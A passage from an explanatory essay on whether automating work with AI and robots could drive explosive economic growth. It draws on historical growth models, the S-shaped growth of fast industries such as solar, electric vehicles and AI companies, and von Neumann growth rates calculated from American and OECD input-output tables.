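If growth accelerates steadily, it should pass through 5%, 10% and 20% a year on its way to 30%, so people would have warning. On Hanson's reading, growth could instead stay near its usual rate until a new mode takes over within a few years. In his illustration, the new mode has almost no effect in 2040 and raises growth to only 6% above its usual rate in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

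Hanson estimates the speed of the next growth mode by assuming that it will exceed the current one by about as much as earlier modes exceeded their predecessors. His three-term curve gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-term curve gives a range of 18 days to four years, because it splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps. With so few past transitions, there is little basis for choosing between these figures. The three-term curve also puts the point at which the industrial mode overtakes the older part of the economy in 2020, but world growth has stayed near 3% a year, apart from the pandemic slump and rebound.

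### Roodman's forecast and the slowdown since 1960

Roodman tested the theory of steady acceleration more rigorously by adding random shocks to the equation and letting their effects carry forward, so that a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy to grow in the next. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. With other choices of data, the median fell between 2041 and 2060.

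He then checked where actual output fell within the range the model would have predicted from the previous observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher in the range, so the model had underestimated the industrial revolution. From 1960 onward, output was lower in the range at each observation, because growth did not accelerate as the model predicted. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding treats this growing series of errors as strong evidence that the model does not describe the world's current path.

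The median forecast date has moved accordingly, from 2031 when Roodman ended his data in 2000 to 2047 with data through 2019. With DeLong's series, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022. The formula for the time remaining helps explain why even 2047 looks early. Leaving the shocks aside, that date requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting from 3% growth, the same value of B gives a date around 2080, and only if acceleration resumes at once.

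In a blog post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, Roodman answered that growth had slowed before and that each slowdown had ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. That is a fair reason not to rule out another acceleration. But unlike earlier slowdowns, the recent one has a known cause other than war or plague.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

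Kremer's loop requires extra output to produce extra people. His fuller model limits how fast families can grow, so once technology improves faster than population can keep up, output per person rises above subsistence. Richer parents can afford more children, but each hour spent raising them means giving up more income, particularly as women's wages rise. Parents also spend more on educating each child, so above a certain income they have fewer children.

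This change, which demographers call the demographic transition, has reached most of the world. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

According to Davidson, growth in the richest economies stopped accelerating around 1880. Higher output there still led to more machines and more research, but no longer to more people, and machines and research alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. Output per person then grew at a roughly constant rate because the number of researchers kept rising while new ideas became harder to find. World growth kept accelerating for longer because population growth in poorer countries was still rising.

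This explanation does not easily fit the American record, where population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in output per person held steady. This could be because a growing share of people worked in research and because ideas arrived from abroad. If so, growth should slow as the number of researchers levels off, and Davidson considers stagnation this century a serious possibility.

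### Machines in place of people

Davidson argues that machines able to do people's work would restore the link between output and new ideas, which broke when richer families began having fewer children. More output would pay for more machines, some of them would do research, and their ideas would raise output again.

Under full automation, an economy can double its workers along with the rest of its capital, which doubles output. If technology also improves by 10% in that time, output rises by a factor of 2.2, which leaves proportionally more to invest in the next round. The growth rate itself can therefore rise, as it did before the demographic transition.

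Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Roodman modeled an economy in which output can be invested to increase every input except natural resources, which have a weight of 10% in production. Growth in his model accelerates unless each doubling of technology cuts the improvement from a given research budget to less than about one five-hundredth of its previous level. Data on American research from 1930 to 2015 suggest that each doubling cuts it only to about an eighth. Falling returns to research are therefore not enough to refute Davidson's argument. The assumption that machines can replace people in both production and research is harder to defend. Many economists expect that some tasks will still need people, and that these tasks will hold growth back.

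Davidson himself concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

### What the early data can show

The historical evidence for this argument depends on output figures that are largely conjecture before about 1800. Published estimates of world population for the same year rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that scholars often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. Some of the numbers may also be wrong. Hanson took a figure of half a million people for about 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper, but Roodman found that multiplying that paper's population density by its land area gives 9.65 million.

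Roodman tested the effect of such errors by raising all his output figures in line with their margins of error, and then lowering them. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050, respectively. The test is reassuring about a general bias, but much less so about errors in the shape of the path, because he moved all the figures in the same direction. Kremer argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found. If a population estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly.

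Kremer also had evidence that relies less on ancient population totals. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. By 1500 their ranking by level of technology matched their ranking by land area, as his model predicts if larger areas started with more people. A random ordering would match one time in 24. The model was less accurate about the size of the gaps. It predicted a population density of 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, while the estimate he used was 0.36. Larger land masses also had more plants and animals to domesticate, so the number of inventors may not have been the main reason for their lead.

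Even if the data were accurate, they might show a jump instead of steady acceleration. Kremer's figures imply that population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 200 BC but by only 0.04% in the first millennium AD. The rate then rose to 0.09% between 1000 and 1500, 0.25% between 1500 and 1800, and 0.59% in the nineteenth century. Anyone who distrusts the early numbers can read this as a long, irregular period of slow growth followed by one jump. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 and found none in the full data, but he found one when he left out the years after 1960.

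The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued against steady acceleration in an essay, and the discussion of it, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, includes a long reply from Roodman. Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative was that growth in each early era was messy but stayed below some rough ceiling. Roodman replied that it matters whether B is above zero, not whether it equals one, as Kremer had found. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that with such poor data, elaborate statistics might be no more enlightening than informal argument.

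If growth sped up in a single jump, the evidence for Kremer's loop would be weaker, because something other than the number of people, such as the rise of organised science, might have started modern growth. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* argues that the case for machine-driven growth would be somewhat weaker but would still stand, since most standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. The forecast dates would lose more support, because Roodman's forecast assumes that growth depends on the size of the economy in a regular way, and a single jump provides no such pattern to extrapolate.

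## The fastest-growing industries

Individual industries have grown several times faster than whole economies. The economies of Japan, South Korea and China grew by 10% or 11% a year in their best decades. American carmakers raised their output by 45% a year for sixteen years, and Chinese sales of electric vehicles have grown by 48% a year for ten years. The growth rate in each row below is the constant yearly rate that would take the first figure to the last.

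| Industry | Unit | Start | End | Growth (% a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, world | gigawatts installed per year | about 1 (2004) | about 600 (2024) | 38 | 2.2 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries, world | gigawatt-hours per year | about 20 (2010) | about 1,000 (2024) | 32 | 2.5 years |
| Electric vehicles, China | vehicles sold per year | 331,000 (2015) | 16.5 million (2025) | 48 | 1.8 years |
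| Cars, United States | cars made per year | 4,192 (1900) | 1.53 million (1916) | 45 | 1.9 years |
| Transistors | number made per year | about 4 million (1955, US only) | 2.5 × 10^20 (2014, world) | 71 | 1.3 years |
| Industrial robots, world | robots installed per year | 121,000 (2010) | 542,000 (2024) | 11 | 6.5 years |
| AI computing capacity, world | multiple of 2022 level | 1 (2022) | about 36 (2025) | 230 | 7 months |

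The car figures come from US government statistics, the Chinese figures from the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, and the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics. The Chinese total includes plug-in hybrids, buses, trucks and exports. The solar, battery and transistor figures are rougher because analysts compile them from many companies' reports, but over such long periods errors have little effect on the growth rates. If the 1955 transistor figure were wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate would change by about two percentage points.

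The last row uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips sold has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025 it equalled that of about 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023. Epoch bases its estimates largely on sales, so some of those chips may not yet have been installed in a data centre.

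The two fastest rows measure computing, where manufacturers can raise output by making each unit smaller. A chip factory that fits twice as many transistors on the same piece of silicon doubles its transistor output without processing more silicon. The number of semiconductor devices sold, counting a processor with billions of transistors as one device, grew by only about 9% a year between 1978 and 2018, according to the research firm IC Insights. AI computing capacity has benefited too, because each generation of chips does more calculations than the last.

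Carmakers and battery makers have no such shortcut. The bulky products in the table grew at continuous rates of up to 0.39 per year, well below the 0.59 that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates for a fully automated economy. American aircraft production did double every year during the Second World War, but only for four years.

The table also contains only industries that succeeded, so it shows how fast an industry can grow, not how fast a typical new one does. Robot installations grew the slowest, matching the growth rate of China's GDP in its best decade, and they did almost all of their growing before 2022.

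### AI companies

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has grown faster than any industry in the table. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. It rose to about $9 billion at the end of that year, more than $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the filing for the company's stock market listing, which gives a figure of about $81 billion by 31 October. This 81-fold rise in 22 months is equivalent to doubling about every three and a half months.

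Annualized revenue, or run-rate revenue, is not what a company earned in a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two. The result is what it would earn over a year if sales stayed exactly where they are. For a company that is growing quickly, this is far more than it earned over the past year. If the run rate grows at a constant continuous rate g, then

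revenue over the year = (run rate at the end − run rate at the start) / g

Steady growth in the run rate from $1 billion to $9 billion in a year gives g = 2.2 and revenue of about $3.6 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, about half of its run rate at the end of the year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Revenue was higher than the formula predicts because growth was fastest early in the year. The run rate had already reached $4 billion by July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026).

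Run rates are also hard to check. Anthropic says in its filing that nobody has independently verified the $81 billion, and that the figure can include fees from customers it later finds broke its rules. OpenAI, its main rival, has not published comparable accounts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, while Axios had reported almost $70 billion in late September.

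Accounting revenue is a better guide to Anthropic's recent growth. It was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), then $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. The doubling time lengthened from 2.3 months to 5.4, and revenue rose by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second. But the run rate then jumped by $10 billion in October, after rising by about $5 billion a month since May, so it is too early to say that yearly dollar increases have peaked. Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

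Even accounting revenue overstates what Anthropic adds to GDP, because the company buys so much from other firms. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $19 billion, more than half of revenue over the same period. Much of this money goes to cloud companies for the use of their computers and counts towards those companies' output. However, revenue growth understates the growth in customers' use of the models, because price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

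Many of those computers contain chips from Nvidia, which had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Sales to data centres rose 110% to $107.6 billion. They were $3.8 billion in the same quarter of 2022, so they grew by about 130% a year and doubled every ten months. Computing capacity grew by 230% a year over much of the same period, which suggests that the price of a given amount of computing fell by roughly 30% a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch's estimate also covers chips from other companies.

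### The S-shaped path

New industries usually start with fast percentage growth from a tiny base. They then add roughly the same amount each year for a time, and finally level off as the market fills. The simplest description of this path is the logistic curve. If N is the size of the industry, K is the size at which it fills its market, and r is its initial growth rate, then

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

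Suppose r is 0.40 per year. The growth rate is 0.36 when the industry has filled 10% of its market, 0.20 at the midpoint, and 0.04 when the market is 90% full. The amount added each year, which is the growth rate times N, is largest at the midpoint, called the inflection point.

Chinese electric vehicle sales appear to be in the middle of such a curve. They rose by 158% in 2021 and by more than 90% in 2022, then by 38%, 36% and 28% in the next three years. The increase in the number of vehicles sold per year varied much less: 2.2 million in 2021, then 3.4, 2.6, 3.4 and 3.6 million. The 2025 increase was the largest yet in vehicles, although it was the smallest of the five in percentage terms.

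Growth in American car production had slowed sharply by the 1920s, well before the Depression. Output grew by 45% a year until 1916, but by less than 9% a year from then until 1929, when more than half of American families already owned a car. Carmakers did not beat their 1929 output until 1949, a delay explained mostly by the Depression and the Second World War.

The best-known study of this path in energy is *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009) by Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked for the oil company Shell. They compared the growth of world production from several energy technologies, including nuclear power, liquefied natural gas, wind and solar. Each new technology tended to grow about tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, until it supplied around 1% of the world's energy. After that its growth became roughly linear, and it settled at some share of the market.

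Kramer and Haigh attributed the early limit to the time companies need to build a demonstration plant, fix its faults, build larger plants and train people to run them. At tenfold per decade, a thousandfold expansion takes thirty years. The later limit comes from the long life of energy equipment. Power stations and similar plants last 25 to 50 years, so owners need to replace only 2% to 4% of them each year. Manufacturers can sell faster than that only if demand grows or owners scrap equipment that still works.

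Solar power has since exceeded both limits. World solar generation rose from about 20 terawatt-hours in 2009 to about 2,130 in 2024, according to the think tank Ember, or about 36% a year. Solar passed 1% of world energy around 2019, if its output is counted as the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce the same electricity. It then grew by about 25% a year for the next five years instead of settling into linear growth. Nuclear power fits the pattern better, because its growth slowed sharply at the end of the 1980s.

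*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) measures a technology's growth in individual countries by how much it adds in a year as a share of the country's total electricity supply. If solar panels go from supplying 5.0% of a country's electricity to 5.6%, while the total stays the same, they have grown by 0.6% of supply on this measure, but by 12% in the usual sense. Countries at different stages can be compared this way because a tiny base does not automatically make growth look fast.

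Nanowerk's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* (2021) describes how researchers fitted S-curves to data from 60 countries and picked out those where growth had stabilized after the initial acceleration. Growth in these countries had typically peaked at 0.8% of electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. The middle half of them peaked between 0.6% and 1.1% for wind, and between 0.4% and 0.9% for solar. At the typical peak rate, a country would take 50 years to raise solar's share of its electricity by 30 percentage points. Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C needed worldwide growth of more than 1.3% a year for wind and 1.4% for solar.

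Ember estimates that the world added about 474 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2024, more than half of it in China. The increase was about 1.5% of total supply, more than twice the typical national peak that Cherp and colleagues had found. Their peaks accurately described what those countries had done so far, but solar could grow faster once panels became much cheaper.

*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) explains why such estimates can mislead. When researchers use past data to estimate where an S-curve levels off, the result depends heavily on the last few years of data. A temporary slowdown caused by a recession or a change in subsidies can look like the end of growth.

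Their own study was about electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The world had about 0.6 gigawatts of them in 2021 and would need 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050 to reach climate neutrality in the scenarios they used, or growth of about 35% a year for 29 years. To see whether this was feasible, they assumed that electrolysers would grow as wind and solar did between 1995 and 2010, when those technologies grew fastest in relative terms.

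They then simulated thousands of paths. Each began with uncertain values for global capacity in 2023 and the early growth rate, which averaged 3.5 gigawatts and 39% a year. Capacity followed an S-curve towards the size of the market, which grew from 254 gigawatts in 2030 to 3,600 in 2050 as more factories and vehicles became able to use hydrogen. Until 2035, hydrogen made this way supplied less than 1% of the energy that users consume worldwide in at least three quarters of the simulations. By 2040, capacity in the middle half of the simulations ranged from 246 to 1,121 gigawatts.

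The range is so wide because small differences in growth rates compound. The middle half of the early growth rates ran from 31% to 47% a year. Without saturation, 17 years of growth would multiply capacity by about 100 at 31% a year and by about 700 at 47%.

The assumed starting capacity proved too high. Developers had announced 7.1 gigawatts of new electrolysers for 2023 but finished only about 0.9 on time. High costs and a lack of customers held them back, which suggests that solar and wind were a generous benchmark for electrolysers. Solar and wind produced electricity, which already had customers and grids to deliver it.

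The same study also tested faster growth rates, taken from cases such as wartime aircraft production, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and the early internet. At those rates, growth in electrolysers could quickly overcome the shortage. But Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?* points out that no energy technology has sustained the yearly doublings that a 2030 hydrogen target would have required.

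### What a fast industry adds to GDP

GDP growth weights each industry's growth by its share of GDP, so an industry that makes up 0.5% of GDP and doubles in a year adds only half a percentage point. If the rest of the economy grows by 2%, total growth is about 2.5%.

If the industry keeps doubling every year at constant prices, its share of the economy and its contribution to growth also roughly double each year. Total growth would be about 3% in the second year, 5.6% in the fourth and 14% in the sixth. It would pass 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, in the eighth year. By then the industry would make up more than half of the economy. No industry has come close to this, because markets saturate and prices fall long before then.

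Nvidia is large enough for this arithmetic to matter. Its latest quarterly revenue, annualized, is about $463 billion, or roughly 0.4% of a world GDP of around $120 trillion. Its value added is a smaller share. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is less than 0.06% of world GDP.

Falling prices keep a fast-growing industry's share of GDP small. Suppose the industry at 0.5% of GDP still doubles its output every year but cuts its prices by 40% a year. Customers then spend only 20% more each year. After five years, the industry makes up about 1.1% of the economy instead of nearly 13%, and another doubling of output adds about one percentage point to growth instead of 13.

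Output of a product has repeatedly grown much faster than spending on it because its price fell. Solar installations grew 600-fold between 2004 and 2024, but the price of panels fell by roughly 95% after inflation, partly because manufacturers learned from experience. Spending on panels therefore rose only about thirtyfold, or 19% a year. Transistors are a more extreme case. Manufacturers produced tens of trillions of times as many in 2014 as in 1955, yet the whole semiconductor industry's sales equaled only about 0.6% of world GDP in 2024.

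Cheaper chips also make other industries more productive, a benefit that spending on chips does not fully capture. Output per hour in American business grew about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995 and about 3% a year in the decade after. Economists credit computers with much of the increase. But even with help from one of the fastest-growing industries in history, annual growth rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the effect faded after about 2005.

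Fast-growing industries also take some of their sales from older products. Annual sales of electric vehicles in China rose by about 15 million between 2020 and 2025, while annual sales of other vehicles fell by about 6 million. About two fifths of the increase therefore replaced petrol and diesel vehicles, and that part added to GDP only to the extent that the new vehicles were worth more than the old ones. A whole economy cannot grow this way, because it has no outside competitor to take customers from.

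### Where fast industries get their inputs

Every industry in the table also drew its workers, materials and machines from a larger economy that was growing slowly. About 450,000 Americans, roughly 1% of all workers, made motor vehicles and their parts in 1929. An industry of that size could double its workforce by hiring one in a hundred workers from elsewhere.

So many of Ford's workers quit in 1913 that it had to hire about 52,000 people to maintain a workforce of about 14,000. The next year it roughly doubled pay to $5 a day, and people queued outside the factory for jobs. Ford could fill its factory by paying more than other employers, but doubling pay everywhere would not have doubled the country's workforce.

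Until the early 2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used surplus and rejected silicon from chip factories as their main material. When solar demand outgrew this supply, the price of purified silicon rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008, and panels stopped getting cheaper for several years. The shortage ended once chemical companies had built new plants. Solar kept growing throughout, but its growth depended on these companies' willingness to spend billions of dollars on supplying it.

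AI companies depend on the rest of the economy even more heavily. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous twelve months, while its workforce grew by 170%, to about 5,300. It needed relatively few new employees because it bought computing from others. The company has signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Buying computing quickly is expensive, and Nolan reports that Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on capacity it bought under short-term contracts.

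Nvidia designs chips but has other companies make them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. The latest increase was mostly for memory chips, which phone and computer makers also need.

In each case, the supplier could grow much more slowly than its fastest-growing customer because that customer began as a small part of its business. Between 1900 and 1916, American car production grew by 45% a year, while steel output grew by about 9% and the economy by between 3% and 4%. Steelmakers could keep up with the carmakers' demand by sending them a growing share of their steel. Once a customer takes most of the steel, that share can't rise much further, so the customer can grow only about as fast as the steel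 industry unless it uses less steel per product.

The record for industries is therefore weak evidence that a whole economy could grow at 45% a year. It does show that companies can recruit and train people, build factories and manage their expansion at that pace for more than a decade, so organisational problems need not limit growth to the rates of Japan or China. But for a whole economy to grow that fast, steelworks, power stations and machine-tool factories would have to grow at about the same rate, which the growth of the industries in the table did not require.

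The S-curve is also weak evidence that growth in a whole economy must level off. Car sales levelled off because most families who wanted a car had one, but those families went on to buy refrigerators and televisions. A whole economy has no fixed market to fill, because its output is also income that its members can spend. If a fully automated economy reinvested most of its output, its main customers would be its own factories, and their demand for steel and machines would grow as they did.

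## How fast capital goods can reproduce themselves

The time an economy would need to double its steelworks, machine factories and power stations together depends on what each industry uses up to make its product and how much equipment it needs. Governments collect figures on both.

Economists can use these figures to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow with fixed production methods and full reinvestment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts it at 0.56 to 0.79 per year for American industry if machines replaced workers, before allowing for construction delays and costlier mining and energy. At those rates, output would double every 11 to 15 months.

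### Input-output tables

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. Each column lists what one industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. The column for aluminium smelting includes ore and electricity, and the column for aircraft includes aluminium. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles their answers into tables. This takes so long that the latest detailed table covers 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

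With such a table, an economist can trace the indirect effects of making more of something. Making more aircraft requires more aluminium, which requires more electricity and eventually more power stations, and those contain aluminium too. Each round is smaller than the last, and Leontief's method adds them all up at once. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. This suggests that what industries buy from one another changes slowly enough to support a five-year projection. The projection's accuracy is weaker evidence for the equipment figures, which matter just as much for growth.

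### An economy with two products

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and needs no workers. Making a machine takes 0.4 units of steel, and making a unit of steel uses up 0.1 units of steel. A plant that makes one machine a year needs 0.5 machines as equipment, and a mill that makes one unit of steel a year needs 1.5 machines.

Let this economy make 9 machines a year. They take 3.6 units of steel, so the mills have to produce 4 units, because they use up 0.4 themselves. The machine plants hold 4.5 machines and the mills hold 6, which makes 10.5 in total. If all nine new machines go into new plants and mills, the growth rate is

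g = 9 / 10.5 = 0.86 per year

Output doubles in just under ten months if plants and mills keep growing in the same proportion. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, 1.05 of the nine new ones replace them, leaving 7.95 for expansion. The growth rate then falls to 7.95/10.5, or 0.76 a year.

Each machine in the machine plants makes two machines a year, so the growth rate would be 2.0 if making steel took no equipment. The equipment needed in the mills lowers the rate to 0.86. Halving that equipment would raise the growth rate to 1.2, and so would halving the steel in each machine.

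### The general equation

With hundreds of industries, the bookkeeping is the same but needs matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. On a path where all industries grow at the rate g and nobody consumes anything,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The matrix A holds the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a machine. D holds the replacements for worn-out capital per unit of output. B holds the capital that each industry must own per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital that growth requires. Rearranging gives

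(I − A − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The equation means that the matrix on the left multiplies every industry's output by the same number, 1/g. Mathematicians call such a number an eigenvalue. A matrix usually has several, but here only the largest goes with a positive output for every industry, while the others would require some industries to produce negative amounts. The growth rate is therefore the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. This assumes that the industries can produce more than they use up. If a ton of steel took more than a ton of steel to make, the economy could not grow at all.

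For the two products without wear, the largest eigenvalue is 1.17 years, which is the time the economy's capital takes to produce an equal quantity of new capital. The inverse is 0.86 per year.

John von Neumann's own model was more general. He presented it at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German in 1937. The English translation is *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). The model allows several ways of making the same product, and one process can make several products at once. It accounts for ageing equipment by treating a used machine as one of the products of the process that used it. The economy uses only processes that cover their costs, and a good in surplus has a price of zero. Von Neumann used a fixed-point argument, set out in HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, to prove that outputs and prices meeting these conditions exist. The interest rate then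 equals the growth rate, so an economy that grows at 0.8 per year would also have an interest rate of about 0.8.

Von Neumann treated the goods workers consume as another input to production and assumed that any number of workers would be available if those goods were supplied, which describes robots much better than people.

Economists began applying such models to real tables in the 1960s. Jinkichi Tsukui used Japan's tables to study how to build up its industry as efficiently as possible, and András Bródy made related calculations in Hungary. They were planning for economies that had to house and feed human workers, so their results do not measure how fast machines alone could multiply.

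### American industry without workers

Binder reduces the 2017 American table to 398 industries. For capital, he uses official estimates of the value of each industry's equipment and buildings, divided into about 60 types. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2% to 4%. He adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that private industry depends on, which raises the capital in the model from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

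A much cruder calculation gives a similar answer. American GDP in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion, so $34 trillion of capital is about 1.7 years of GDP. If all of GDP could go into more capital of the same kind, the stock would grow by about 57% per year before subtracting wear. Jones's ratio of three years of GDP is higher largely because it includes housing, which an economy of machines would not need to reproduce.

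With free labour and today's working hours, the full calculation gives 0.61. This is higher than the crude figure, even though it accounts for wear, because the fastest-growing economy has a different mix of industries. Construction, for example, rises from 4.7% to 19.5% of output, and builders own little equipment relative to the value of what they build.

Machine labour would not be free, so Binder adds two more industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, replaces four people who each earn $70,000 a year, which is about 10 cents of robot for every dollar of yearly wages. Nobody makes robots of this kind in volume, so he blends the lists of inputs for machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment. The data centres run the robots' control systems and the AI systems that replace office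 workers. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. It replaces 130 workers, which is about 5 cents of equipment for every dollar of yearly wages.

These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56. Robots make up just 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres 0.5%. Machinery makes up 17.1%, up from 1.1% today, and basic metals 6.7%, up from 0.6%.

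The number of hours the plants run matters more. Running a steel mill for longer does not change how much ore goes into a ton of steel, but it lets the same mill make more steel each year, so less mill is needed for each ton of yearly output. If every plant in the two-product economy ran 50% longer, the same output would take 7 machines instead of 10.5, and growth without wear would rise from 0.86 to 1.29. The table gives Binder's results for four levels of use.

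| How much plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| All 168 hours of the week, without stoppages | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

The middle two rows rely on a Census Bureau survey that asks factory managers how much their plants could produce. Civil emergency planners used the same kind of data in the 1980s to estimate what American industry could make in a crisis. The third row, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls emergency use, allows time for maintenance, changing tools and letting equipment cool. Most of the later estimates are based on this row. Few managers have run a plant this way for long, so their answers are informed guesses.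 The survey covers only manufacturing, so construction, the largest industry in the fast-growing economy, needs separate figures based on working hours.

Binder expects robots to achieve a rate between those in the last two rows, since they could do repairs and change tools faster than people. The rates in the table assume that a machine lasts the same number of years however long it runs each week, but harder use may wear machines out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, the rate in the third row would fall by about 0.025 and the rate in the last row by about 0.09.

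No single industry determines how fast the economy can reproduce its capital. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly each industry could replace its own capital if it only had to supply its own product and everything else were free. Machine-tool makers would need about a month, and steelworks less than three weeks. The whole economy takes much longer because each industry also has to supply all the others.

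### Other countries

To check whether the result is specific to American data, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The international tables are less detailed, with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies report profits from production elsewhere, and Britain, whose capital figures look faulty. Results for the other 16 range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54.

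The rate for the United States is 0.54 in these tables and 0.61 in the detailed one. Binder attributes the gap to merging industries that need a lot of capital with industries that need little, which would mean the other countries' rates are slightly too low as well.

The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of American statistics. But every country's figure relies on the same assumptions about automation, so comparing countries does not test those assumptions. The comparison also leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer, because Binder could not find reliable data for it.

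### Methods suited to machine workers

American manufacturers chose their methods for an economy with expensive workers and cheap loans. An economy of machines would have cheap labor and expensive loans, so the third part of the series estimates how much faster it could grow by changing its methods without inventing anything.

The change Binder is most confident about is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens, car parks, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year. Both figures include construction delays, and assume round-the-clock operation and builders who match the speed of today's fastest projects.

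Another change is to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The yearly cost of using a machine is roughly

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + share lost to wear each year)

Suppose a firm can buy either a $100 machine that loses 5% of its capacity a year or a $70 machine that loses 14%. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable machine costs $10 a year and the flimsy one $13.30, so the firm buys the durable one. At a rate of 80%, which von Neumann's model implies for an economy growing that fast, the durable machine costs $85 a year and the flimsy one $66. Durability is worth little in such an economy. If output doubles every year, the economy grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long contributes a negligible share of output by the end.

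More than half of the estimated gain from this change comes from cheaper factories and other buildings, and this part of the estimate is among the least certain in the work. Binder asked the AI model Claude how far engineers could cut the capital in each type of equipment, and he acknowledges that no measurements support its answers.

The remaining changes concern how plants operate. American statistics show that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap by supplying better management, research and skills. Plants could also use more labour and less equipment, because robots would do the work for about 8% of today's wages. How far they could go is uncertain, because the available estimates come from small changes in wages and Binder applies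 them to a fall of more than 90%.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 |
| Without buildings and services for human workers | 0.88 |
| With all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 |
| Cheapest methods since 1947 for the most comparable goods, without buildings and services for human workers | 1.12 |
| Cheapest methods since 1947 for all comparable goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment as well | 1.69 to 1.84 |

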